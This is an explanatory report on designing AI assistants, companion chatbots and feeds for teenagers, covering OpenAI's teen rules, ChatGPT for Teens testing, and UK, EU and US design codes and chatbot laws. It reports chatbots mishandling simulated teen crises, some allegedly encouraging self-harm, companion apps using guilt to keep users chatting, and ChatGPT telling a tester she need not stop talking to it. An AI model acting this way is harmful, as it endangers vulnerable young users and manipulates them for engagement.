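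The evidence of acute danger is more direct. Saha and colleagues cite tests in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to help in only 10%. The September review by Nagata and colleagues describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These are self-reports, and some teenagers may have interpreted a clumsy reply as encouragement, but even a fraction of that number would be serious. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. A chatbot can fail in a crisis whether or not it weakens anyone's social skills, so companies have reason to fix such failures without waiting for research on development.

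### Studies that follow young people over time

Most studies of emotional reliance survey people only once, so they cannot show whether AI companions make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek them out. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found accounts of comfort, attachment, dependence and neglected schoolwork in Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers. These accounts show what can happen, but people who post about their relationship with a chatbot are unlikely to be typical users.

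The September review describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Struggling teenagers became more dependent partly because they used AI to escape or to find company. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, also covers a cross-lagged study of adolescents.

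Mental health and skill with people are different things. A boy who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may feel calmer than one who argues with his friends, but be worse at settling an argument when he is 20. To detect that, researchers would have to measure both how he feels and how well he handles disagreement.

Studies of other groups give mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. Two surveys are too few for the random-intercept model. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. It found that support from chatbots predicted lower loneliness at one point but also more social anxiety later, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers had enough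 surveys to try the model, but it did not produce a usable solution, so their results may partly reflect stable differences between students.

Experiments can rule out such differences, but they have been short. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for three weeks or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is a reason not to assume that companions are unusually addictive, although people told to chat with a companion may become less attached than those who seek one out. The same paper cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye, which kept them talking longer.

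No study has yet followed adolescents long enough to show lasting change in how they learn or relate to people. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study. Data from their phones should show more reliably how digital conversations affect relationships from month to month. Finding out whether heavy use at 13 makes it harder to keep a close friend at 25 would take more than a decade, and companies will have replaced today's assistants many times by then.

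## How assistants and recommenders can weigh wishes against interests

Companies have to decide how their assistants will respond before those studies are finished. When the 14-year-old asks for an opening paragraph, even writing it involves a decision about how much her present wish should count. Designers have several options between doing what she asks and refusing.

### Six methods

A default is the setting a user starts with and can change. For example, a video service might turn autoplay off by default on teenagers' accounts. This barely overrides their wishes, since they can change the setting in a few seconds, although many people never do.

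Friction makes a choice slower or harder without removing it. For example, a feed might pause for ten seconds after every twentieth clip. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the pause makes the user less likely to continue to the next clip on impulse alone. But friction mostly stops people from acting on weak wishes, and these are not always the bad ones. A girl who is mildly curious about flamenco may give up during a pause that a compulsive viewer sits through.

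With slower adaptation, a recommender takes longer to act on new behaviour. A simple recommender might track interest in a topic, from 0 to 1, as a running average:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × today's behaviour

Here α sets how much the latest day counts. Suppose a girl with no previous interest in dieting starts watching diet clips every day, and each day she watches counts as 1. If α is 0.3, the estimate of her interest reaches 0.66 after three days and 0.99 after two weeks. If α is 0.03, it reaches only 0.09 and 0.35, and takes about eleven weeks to pass 0.9. A low α therefore keeps a passing interest from having much effect on her feed, but it also makes the estimate fall slowly. If she stops watching after eleven weeks, the estimate is still about 0.6 two weeks later, compared with less than 0.01 if α is 0.3. A designer could avoid this by using a low α when an interest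 grows and a high one when it fades.

A recommender can also rank by stated goals, after asking the user what she wants from it:

score = (1 − g) × predicted response + g × match with the stated goal

Suppose the 14-year-old has said she wants to learn the guitar. A comedy clip has a predicted response of 0.8 and no match with her goal, while a lesson has a predicted response of 0.3 and a full match of 1. The lesson ranks first once g is above one-third. This method puts her stated wish above the one her behaviour shows, though both are present wishes. It also depends on the goal being a good one, because a user who types "lose ten kilos" will get more diet clips.

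An assistant can give guidance instead of a finished answer. When the girl asks for a paragraph, it asks her what her essay will argue. This overrides her wish further, because she doesn't get the paragraph, though she may still get her essay done. Refusing to help overrides her wish completely, at least on that service.

| Method | How she can still get what she wanted | Will she notice? |
|---|---|---|
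| Changeable default | Change a setting | If she looks |
| Friction | Wait or confirm | Yes |
| Slower adaptation | Search for it, or keep watching for weeks | Probably not |
| Ranking by stated goals | Scroll further or change the goal | Partly, since she set the goal |
| Guidance | Do part of the work, or insist on the answer | Yes |
| Refusal | Use another service | Yes |

Slower adaptation is milder than refusal, but users cannot object to it if they don't know about it, so a company that uses it should tell them.

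### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version of that year, the company aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. Two months later it added Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

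- Put teenagers' safety first, even where that gets in the way of another aim.
- Encourage them to turn to people they know offline and to other help they can trust.
- Avoid talking down to them, but don't treat them as adults either.
- Tell them clearly what to expect.

Only the first commitment includes a rule for conflicts, and many conflicts between wishes and interests have nothing to do with safety. A request for a history paragraph puts nobody in danger, so the four commitments alone don't settle whether ChatGPT should write it.

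OpenAI has since made the rules more specific. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes the revised wording, under which a model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a user under 18 or claim to be conscious. It should also not take part in first-person sexual or violent role play, even if the role play isn't graphic.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also covers requests that people may regret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. A model may point out what a user has overlooked, for instance before they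 send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

That is good advice for an adult with settled aims. A 14-year-old may have few such aims to reflect on, so inviting her to think again could leave her still undecided. But the warning applies even more strongly to her, because a model has less basis for predicting what she will eventually want. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

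### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI put these rules into a product in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that switches on when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. This version uses the same models as ordinary ChatGPT, with different settings, instructions and filters.

When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT for Teens can suggest Study Mode, which works through the problem with questions and hints. It also reminds users to take breaks. It is supposed to avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off.

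A feature called Study Hours sets times when new chats start in Study Mode. Either a teenager or a parent can choose the times. A 14-year-old who sets them herself is using a wish she formed while calm to restrain a later one, whereas parents who set them are restraining her wishes with their own.

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after the launch and rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. A teenager could leave Study Mode during Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix that ChatGPT added to each prompt. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that ChatGPT offered testers a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time during hours a parent had set. An easy exit is reasonable when the teenager chose the hours, because it keeps Study Mode a default, but it is a fault when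 a parent set them and thought they were a limit.

The results for teenagers in crisis were more worrying. Fowler reports that when clinicians judged that a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT's answers included a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific health professional fell from 68% to 58%. ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, but that does little for those who don't have one.

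OpenAI disputes the findings. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls had fully activated. That delay might explain why parents received no alerts when testers described suicidal thoughts on new accounts, although Fowler says some failures came well after the activation period. The delay is less likely to explain the fall in crisis referrals, which shouldn't depend on whether a parent has linked an account. Other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks could also have affected the comparison. Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates.

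The tests show what ChatGPT said to adults posing as teenagers, but they don't show whether real teenagers learn more or become less dependent. OpenAI reports "promising gains" from its own early evaluation of tools such as Study Mode.

### What other companies have built

In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower the limit. Under-18s can still make videos and stories with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one of the replacements, a visual story in which users choose how the plot develops. Stories may be safer than open-ended chat, but the company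 still benefits when teenagers spend longer on them.

Meta has concentrated on what parents can see. Its assistant, Meta AI, alerts them when their children have chats related to self-harm or suicide (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In 2025 Google added an optional mode called Guided Learning, which resembles Study Mode, to its assistant, Gemini. Since 2023 its video service, YouTube, has limited repeated recommendations of certain kinds of video to teenagers, including videos that idealise particular body weights.

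Few such safeguards have good evidence behind them. For most of the risks in the 100 studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and tested fewer, and the tests often measured technical performance rather than whether the safeguards reduced harm to young people.

### A feed that loosens with age

No large platform has yet adopted the most detailed plan for recommenders. Garg and colleagues propose changing how a feed works in three stages:

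| Age | How the feed would work | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | Very little personalisation, no infinite scroll, slower refresh, like counts hidden or less prominent | Prevent early habits |
| 12–15 | Slower adaptation, limits on how intensely it recommends, friction in scrolling and autoplay, less visible likes | Reduce risk when sensitivity to rewards peaks |
| 16–18 and over | Gradually more personalisation, with ranking that users can inspect and change | Support independence |

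Each stage would come with lessons, starting with basic online safety and moving on to how algorithms work and how to manage one's own use. Garg and colleagues argue that a ban only delays this learning. They also expect companies to resist the plan because it would reduce the use that brings in revenue.

The plan lets a young person practise making choices while the stakes are low, but it treats everyone of the same age alike. A 15-year-old who has watched astronomy videos for two years would get the same slow feed as one who discovered astronomy this week. A better rule might also depend on how long an interest has lasted and what it is about. It would override fewer settled wishes, but the company would have to keep longer records of what each child watches.

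### A homework answer wanted tonight

At half past nine at night, a 14-year-old asks an assistant to write the opening paragraph of a history essay due in the morning. Those who would follow her wishes think the assistant should write it, perhaps after offering to help her plan. Others, who want to protect the future adult, would have it first ask about her argument, because pupils in the Turkish trial who practised with a plain chatbot did worse when they had to work alone. Parents could take either side, since some would rather she got to sleep. A minimum age that excluded her would leave her with her textbook, which prepared pupils in that trial for the test as well as the tutoring chatbot did.

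The first two views differ most when she asks a second time. She loses almost no practice if the assistant writes one paragraph for her, so how often she has asked this term matters more than what she wants tonight. A sensible assistant would offer guidance first and give her the paragraph if she insists. If most evenings end that way, it would make the paragraph harder to get. To do this, it would have to keep a record of her homework habits, which she may dislike.

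If she hands in the assistant's paragraph as her own, she also misleads her teacher, who is trying to find out what she can do. This reason for the assistant to hold back would apply equally to a 40-year-old at an evening class.

### A feed that follows an interest in dieting

A classmate teases a 13-year-old about her weight, and that night she watches four diet clips to the end. A feed that adapts quickly could be full of diet clips by the weekend. She never asked for more, so the service can follow her wishes without adding them. If she searches for healthy lunches, the service can show her some without changing the rest of her feed.

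On the protective view, a service should limit the diet clips it shows a 13-year-old girl even if she keeps watching them, because an eating disorder can do permanent damage and the clips may be creating the wish they appear to satisfy. Her parents might want to know what she is watching, but they might also be encouraging her to diet. A minimum age of 16 would keep her off the feed for now, but she could see the same feed in three years.

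Companies have tried two kinds of limit. Meta announced in *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) that it would restrict the sensitive content teenagers see on Instagram and Facebook. This helps with extreme posts, but most diet clips are harmless individually. YouTube's limit on repeated recommendations works better against a build-up of ordinary clips. But a cap on their share of the feed may not be enough. If one clip in twenty can be about dieting, a girl who sees 200 clips a day could still see ten, so the service would also need a daily limit.

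Slower adaptation works badly here on its own. After eleven weeks of daily diet clips, even the slow recommender would treat dieting as one of her main interests, just when she may be in the most danger. Although a lasting interest in astronomy is a good reason to show her more of it, wanting to lose weight for that long may be a symptom of an eating disorder.

### A question her parents would forbid

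The 15-year-old with devout parents asks an assistant about her attraction to girls and about people who leave her faith. The first two views both imply that the assistant should answer, one because the questions are hers to ask and the other because she needs accurate information to reason well. Her parents would want the assistant to tell her to talk to them instead. If the law barred her from using assistants, she would probably search the web.

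The hardest question is who finds out what a young user asks. Meta AI shows parents the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). This is a reasonable compromise for a topic such as algebra. But if a teenager asks about her sexuality, the label "sexuality" would reveal almost everything, while the broader label "relationships" would reveal much less. If she knew that her parents could see the label, she might not ask at all. OpenAI notifies parents only in limited high-risk situations and restricts what it shares.

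People often refuse a young person's wish because its effects may be permanent. When a teenager wants an assistant to keep her question from her parents, the same reasoning supports granting her wish, because telling them can't be undone, while she can forget or reject the answer she gets. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care when a teenager asks them to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. That rule could harm her if the company treated parents' disapproval as a sign of danger.

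### A companion chatbot that seems to help

A 15-year-old boy changed schools in September and has made no friends there. He talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every night and has said for months that it is the best part of his day, which makes his wish the most settled of the four.

Following the boy's wishes would mean letting him keep the chatbot. Someone protecting his long-term interests would ask whether he is also getting practice talking with people. Research can't yet show whether the chatbot will help or hurt him in the long run. His parents may therefore be the best judges, since they know whether he had friends at his old school. Supporters of a minimum age for chatbot use would end the chats, as Character.AI did for minors.

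If a teenager's main comfort is talking to a chatbot, ending the chats means taking that comfort away on a date that someone else chose. A daily limit that shrinks over several weeks would make the loss less sudden. TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* reports that some teenagers on Character.AI's Reddit forum were disappointed but thought the company was right. They may not speak for the teenagers who depend on the chatbot most.

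A less drastic approach would be to keep the chatbot but remove what serves the company more than the boy, such as claims to have feelings or appeals to stay when he says goodnight. It can be hard to tell which replies those are. Fowler reports that when a tester told ChatGPT her other friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply could have come from respect for her right to choose or from a company's wish to keep her talking. Asking what her friends had noticed would have been better.

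A boy who talks to a chatbot knows how he feels after a conversation, but he can't know whether he would have made friends without it. One practical check is to ask him each month whether he has talked to anyone new. If he has, there is little reason to interfere. If he has started turning down invitations, a shorter daily limit and a conversation with an adult would be better justified.

### What decides the cases

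The cases differ in four respects that help to decide how far a designer should go:

| Wish | Can the user undo the effects? | Ability at stake | How settled is the wish? | Who gains from granting it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework answer | Yes for one, less easily for years of them | Reasoning | It may pass by morning | User and company |
| More diet clips | Not always | Self-control, along with health | The recommender inferred it from a few clips | Mostly the company |
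| Private answer | Yes, unless her parents find out | Reasoning, which the answer supports | She stated it herself | Mostly the user |
| Companion chatbot | Unknown | Close relationships | He has repeated it for months | User and company |

All four considerations favour strong limits on the diet clips and answering the private question. The homework and companion chatbot cases are harder because the considerations conflict.

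Designers should first consider whether the effects can be reversed, because nobody can correct a permanent mistake later. If they can, a designer can start with the mildest method that protects the ability at stake and see whether it works. A settled wish usually deserves more weight, but less if the system helped to produce it, as may be true of the boy's nightly chats. If the company gains from granting a wish, that is a reason to check its judgement more carefully, but not to refuse the wish, since companies also profit from good homework help.

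### Whether designers are imposing their own values

A critic could say that this lets designers impose their own tastes in the name of helping users develop. OpenAI wants teenagers to work through problems, take breaks and spend time with people offline. Many parents agree, but these are still values, and they are harder to dispute when a company presents them as science. OpenAI has written that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, but it has accepted part of that role with teenagers.

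Some of its rules are open to this criticism. Read literally, the rule on violent role play would stop a 16-year-old from playing a knight in a sword fight, even though she can read about sword fights in the school library. The commitment to offline relationships also poorly suits a disabled or rural teenager whose closest friends are online.

Designers can test a rule by applying it to behavior they admire. OpenAI praises teenagers who used ChatGPT to build a search-and-rescue system and a library of audio games for blind students. Suppose one 15-year-old spends three hours a night writing software with an assistant, and another spends three hours talking to a companion chatbot. If only the second gets reminders to take a break, the purpose can't be to protect sleep. It may be to protect friendships, but then the company should say so and produce evidence that the reminders help.

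Designers can also ask whether people with very different ideas of a good life would accept the rule. A devout parent and a secular designer can agree that a girl should be able to stop scrolling when she means to, but they won't agree on whether an assistant should encourage her to question her faith, so it shouldn't push her either way. Study Mode does fairly well on this test because almost any life involves working out problems, although it assumes that the homework is worth the effort.

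A feed ranked by watch time favours some ways of living over others, so designers who leave everything to clicks are still open to the criticism that they do the same. They can reduce the harm from their mistakes by choosing milder methods. A teenager can change a default that reflects a designer's taste, but a refusal leaves her no choice on that service, so it needs a reason that people with different values would accept. Designers can also publish their rules, as OpenAI does with the Model Spec, so that teenagers and parents can challenge specific ones. By contrast, users of a video feed can seldom find out how much weight it gives to watch time.

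## Design codes and laws on how products are built

A company can drop its own rules for young users whenever they cost too much, and parents can do little except complain. Lawmakers in several places have therefore begun to write rules too. A design code sets rules for how companies must build and configure services that children are likely to use. It might require a video service to turn off autoplay for a 14-year-old, while leaving her free to open the service and watch what she likes.

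### Why regulate the product

The British online safety charity Internet Matters (2026) wants policy to concentrate on how companies design the services children use. It told the UK government that asking whether children should be online is not enough.

People who disagree about how much a young person's wishes should count can often agree on design rules. These rules override few of a teenager's wishes, since she keeps her access to friends, news and revision videos, and a better product still helps her when she is older. A single change by the company also reaches every young user, including those whose parents have never heard of the setting.

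Design rules have limits, though. Turning off autoplay doesn't make a classmate's cruel message hurt any less. Companies also have to either find out which users are children or give adults the same settings as children. And someone has to decide which features to restrict, often with little evidence about the effects of each one.

### The UK Children's Code

The best-known design code is *Age appropriate design* (2022), usually called the Children's Code, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It took effect in September 2020 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers online services that under-18s in the UK are more likely than not to use, even if the company did not build them for children. These include social media, games, search engines, streaming services and connected toys, and the definition is broad enough to include most assistants.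 Online counselling services are exempt.

The code has 15 standards. Six of them matter most for users whose preferences are still forming:

- Companies should treat children's best interests, a principle taken from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, as a primary consideration in design.
- They should not use children's data in ways that evidence has shown to be bad for their wellbeing.
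- Privacy settings should start at a high level, unless the company has a compelling reason for something else.
- Options that use profiling should start switched off, with the same exception.
- Companies should not use nudges to get children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy.
- Companies should either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk, or apply the standards to everyone.

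Profiling means using data about a person to predict what she will like or do, which is how most recommenders work. On a strict reading, the 14-year-old's video feed should therefore start without using her viewing history. A company could reply that it has a compelling reason to leave profiling on, or that personalisation is the service itself rather than an optional part of it.

ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children's code* defines a nudge as a design feature that steers users towards the path the designer prefers, for example by making one choice more prominent. The code forbids nudges only where they affect privacy. It would forbid a button that tempts a child to watch one more clip only if the button broke a different standard, such as the one on harmful uses of data.

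The code is not a separate law, but the ICO and the courts must take it into account when they decide whether a company has complied with data protection law. The ICO enforces that law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the code has changed

The ICO credits its intervention with several product changes. According to its *Improving online privacy for up to 11.7 million children* (2026), X stopped showing adverts to under-18s and no longer lets them share their location. Viber, a messaging app, turned off personalised adverts for children. BeReal and several other services reduced the location data they publish. These changes limit what strangers and advertisers can learn about children but mostly leave their feeds unchanged. The ICO reports what companies did but doesn't measure whether children slept better or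 felt more in control.

The largest fines have concerned children who were too young to be on a service. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023. In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million and MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. The ICO objected that Reddit had collected data from under-13s who could not understand or control how the company used that data.

Enforcement against recommenders has moved more slowly. In March 2025, the ICO began investigating how TikTok uses children's data for recommendations. Nine months later, it was still defending its demand for information against TikTok's appeal, according to its *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025). BusinessCloud reported that the ICO also asked Meta for information that month. The campaign group 5Rights Foundation welcomed the TikTok investigation in *TikTok, Reddit and Imgur investigated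 for UK Age Appropriate Design Code breach*, but it had already complained of repeated breaches and called for tougher and more open enforcement.

### The European Union's guidelines

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans adverts that target minors by profiling them. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to comply. They recommend making minors' accounts private by default and switching off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and rewards for using a service every day ("streaks"). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its duties. It can fine a company that breaches those duties up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

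Chambers' *Children's privacy enforcement intensifies* notes that the largest platforms must also reduce wider risks to minors, including risks from the design of their recommenders. It argues that the UK and EU approaches are converging. They still differ in scope. The UK code applies to almost any online service that handles children's data, while Article 28 applies to platforms where users share content with the public, so Article 28 may not cover a stand-alone chatbot.

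The EU guidelines are more specific about ranking than the UK code, which mostly treats profiling as something to switch on or off. They advise platforms to give more weight to what young users say they want than to what their behaviour suggests. This advice is better suited to users who want recommendations, but it does little for those who have not yet worked out what to ask for.

### California's design code and free speech

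California based its 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act on the British code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, sued before the law took effect. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes the rulings that followed. A federal judge blocked the whole law in September 2023, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted most of that order in 2024. The judge blocked the whole law again in 2025, and the appeals court lifted part of the second order in March 2026.

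NetChoice's main objection is that the law restricts speech. Under the First Amendment, courts presume a law is unconstitutional if it singles out speech by its topic or message, and the government must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. NetChoice argued that the law depends on content wherever it applies, because a company has to examine its content, such as cartoons or music, to work out whether children are likely to use its service.

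The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) rejected that argument. The law lists six signs that children are likely to use a service. Any one is enough for the law to apply, and two depend only on who the users are, so a taxi app with many young passengers could be covered regardless of what it published. The court faulted NetChoice for considering only companies that publish content.

A social media company can therefore still challenge the law on free-speech grounds as it applies to its own feed. Choosing what to show people resembles a newspaper editor's work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that platforms are expressing themselves when they arrange feeds according to their own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. A video service that ranks clips by predicted watch time may therefore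 have a weaker free-speech claim than one whose staff decide what deserves attention.

Even a precise rule can fail on these grounds. In September 2025 the same appeals court let stand most of another California law, which stops companies from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. But it blocked the law's rule hiding like counts from minors by default, because it treated that rule as a restriction on one kind of speech.

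In the March 2026 ruling, the court also found several parts of the design code too vague. The blocked parts would have stopped companies from profiling children by default, using their data in "materially detrimental" ways, or using manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, to harm their wellbeing. An earlier ruling had blocked a duty to assess risks to children before launching a product. The remaining rules are mostly about privacy. Companies must estimate users' ages or treat everyone as a child, set privacy high by default, explain their policies in suitable language and show children when someone is tracking them.

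Each side called this a victory. NetChoice said five of the six provisions it had challenged were still blocked. EPIC, a privacy group, stressed in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) that the court had refused to strike down the law as a whole. The surviving rules could take effect from early April 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that a new challenge might still delay enforcement, since California had agreed to hold off during an earlier one.

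### UK plans for feeds and chatbots

In July 2026 the UK government proposed rules that apply directly to social media feeds. It plans to keep under-16s off social media, and did not want teenagers to go from no access to every feature on their sixteenth birthday. *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) therefore proposes default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds. Services would be closed to them between midnight and 6 a.m. and would send them no notifications during those hours. At all times, videos would not autoplay, and feeds would not use personal information such as the user's interests or past activity. Teenagers could turn off all of these restrictions in their settings.

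The plan leaves infinite scroll in place, although 81% of respondents in both the full consultation and the children's version called it persuasive, more than any other feature. The government expects teenagers to feel less pressure to keep scrolling when the feed is no longer personalized.

If the company fills that feed with whatever is popular, a 16-year-old who watches four diet clips will not get a feed full of them, but she will still see popular diet clips, as everyone else does. The feed also will not adjust when she takes up the guitar. She could follow guitar teachers herself, which takes more effort but shows more clearly what she wants.

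The government plans compulsory breaks from chatbots for everyone under 18 and has asked experts how long and how frequent they should be. Ministers are worried that children will become attached to chatbots, but breaks limit the length of a session, which is only loosely connected to what the child is using the chatbot for. A boy can grow attached in twenty minutes a night without ever reaching a break. The same rule could interrupt a girl who has spent two hours fixing a program.

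### American laws on chatbots

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common features:

1. All twelve laws make companies tell users that they are talking to an AI system.
2. Ten add protection for minors, usually including blocks on sexual content, limits on tricks that prolong use or create dependence, and controls for parents.
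3. All twelve require a procedure for noticing suicidal users and referring them to help.
4. Several stop chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals.

Most of these laws protect minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Connecticut's law, among the strictest, forbids companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably behave in certain harmful ways, even if the companies have taken reasonable steps to prevent that behavior.

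California passed a second, tougher law, SB 1119, in September. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, publish a safety policy and submit to independent audits. If a child seems in immediate danger of suicide, the company must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line, a choice that matters to a teenager who is afraid of her parents. The law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, so it probably applies to some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions.

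Under Adam's Law, chatbots must also have long-term memory and notifications off by default for children. These defaults protect children's privacy and may make a companion chatbot feel less like a friend. But an assistant without long-term memory can't tell whether a pupil is asking for her first essay paragraph or her fortieth, so it can't respond to a habit that might harm her learning.

New York's governor signed a law on AI chatbots on 28 October. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that companies must check users' ages, with at least one method that does not rely solely on government ID. With users under 18, chatbots may not pretend to have human emotions, claim a personal or romantic relationship, or ask emotional questions unprompted. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of AI models trained on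 unlawfully collected data.

These bans are much easier to follow than an instruction to serve a child's wellbeing, but they may rule out some kind questions. If a 15-year-old has talked to a chatbot every night since he changed schools, it might help him if the chatbot asked whether he has made any friends. Depending on how the state interprets the law, that could count as an unprompted emotional question.

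Few of the rules aimed at feeds and chatbots were in force in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | In force since 2020, with a year to adapt |
| EU guidelines under Article 28 | Published in July 2025, not binding |
| California's design code | Partly blocked |
| UK defaults for 16- and 17-year-olds, and chatbot breaks | Planned, with regulations due by July 2027 |
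| First chatbot laws in New York, California and Hawaii | In force |
| Chatbot laws in the nine other states | Start in 2027 |
| New York's October law | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Adam's Law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |

### What the UK pilots found

The UK government paid for a trial of social media restrictions at home before it announced the overnight limits. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) covers 309 families with a child aged 13 to 17. Researchers interviewed them before and after the four-week trial in May 2026. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and a third deleted the apps. A control group of 78 families changed nothing. The rules covered six services, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, but not WhatsApp or YouTube.

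| Restriction | Followed it completely | Main benefit families reported | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app | 32 of 75 | More deliberate use | Too short for a conversation |
| Overnight curfew | 53 of 81 | Better sleep | Daytime use hardly changed |
| Apps deleted | 51 of 73 | Better concentration | Lost contact with friends |

Families found the curfew the easiest to live with, and many kept it afterwards. But some teenagers used social media more before nine o'clock or early in the morning, and others switched to an old phone or a laptop.

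The trial is better evidence of which limits families can tolerate than of what those limits do. Families joined the group they felt most comfortable with, so those who chose a curfew may have differed from the start. Nobody measured sleep, and volunteers who spend a month on a trial may be inclined to report that it helped. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, called it a feasibility study. He was wrong to say it had no control group, but a control group that families chose for themselves cannot establish cause and effect.

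Woodward's stronger objection is that parents in the trial set up a curfew on the device that began at nine, whereas the planned curfew begins at midnight and teenagers can turn it off. The planned curfew would not affect a 16-year-old who usually puts her phone down at half past eleven. The trial may also have exaggerated the loneliness that restrictions cause, because participants' friends were still online.

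### How many people keep a protective default

The government expects most teenagers to leave the new settings alone, citing an experiment by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which 95% of participants kept their protective defaults. In the experiment, reported in *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), researchers showed 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 an imitation social media feed. After the sixth post, a message invited them to review their settings, which all started at the safest level. About three-quarters looked, and 92% of those changed nothing, with no difference between adults and children. Counting the people who never looked, about 94% or 95% of participants kept their defaults.

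The experiment tested defaults for location sharing, suggested contacts and messages from strangers, not the ones the government is planning. Participants gave nothing up by blocking messages from strangers, because the pretend platform had no messaging. But a 16-year-old with a real account would notice the loss of her personalised feed every time she opened the app, and her friends could show her how to get it back.

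Ofcom's earlier experiments were more like the planned defaults because they concerned what appears in a feed. When the researchers preselected an option not to see harmful content, 69% of children kept it. When they preselected a feed with less sensitive content, 42% of adults kept it. Both figures are far below 95%, and they are probably a better guide to what will happen when companies turn personalised feeds off by default.

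### Whether "best interests" can guide an engineer

California argued that companies could take the meaning of "best interests" from family law. The phrase works in a family court because a judge applies it to one child after hearing evidence about her. The appeals court rejected California's argument because, as Cooley explains, a company has to decide in advance for children as a class. The court also thought it unclear whether a law against material harm would cover "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*).

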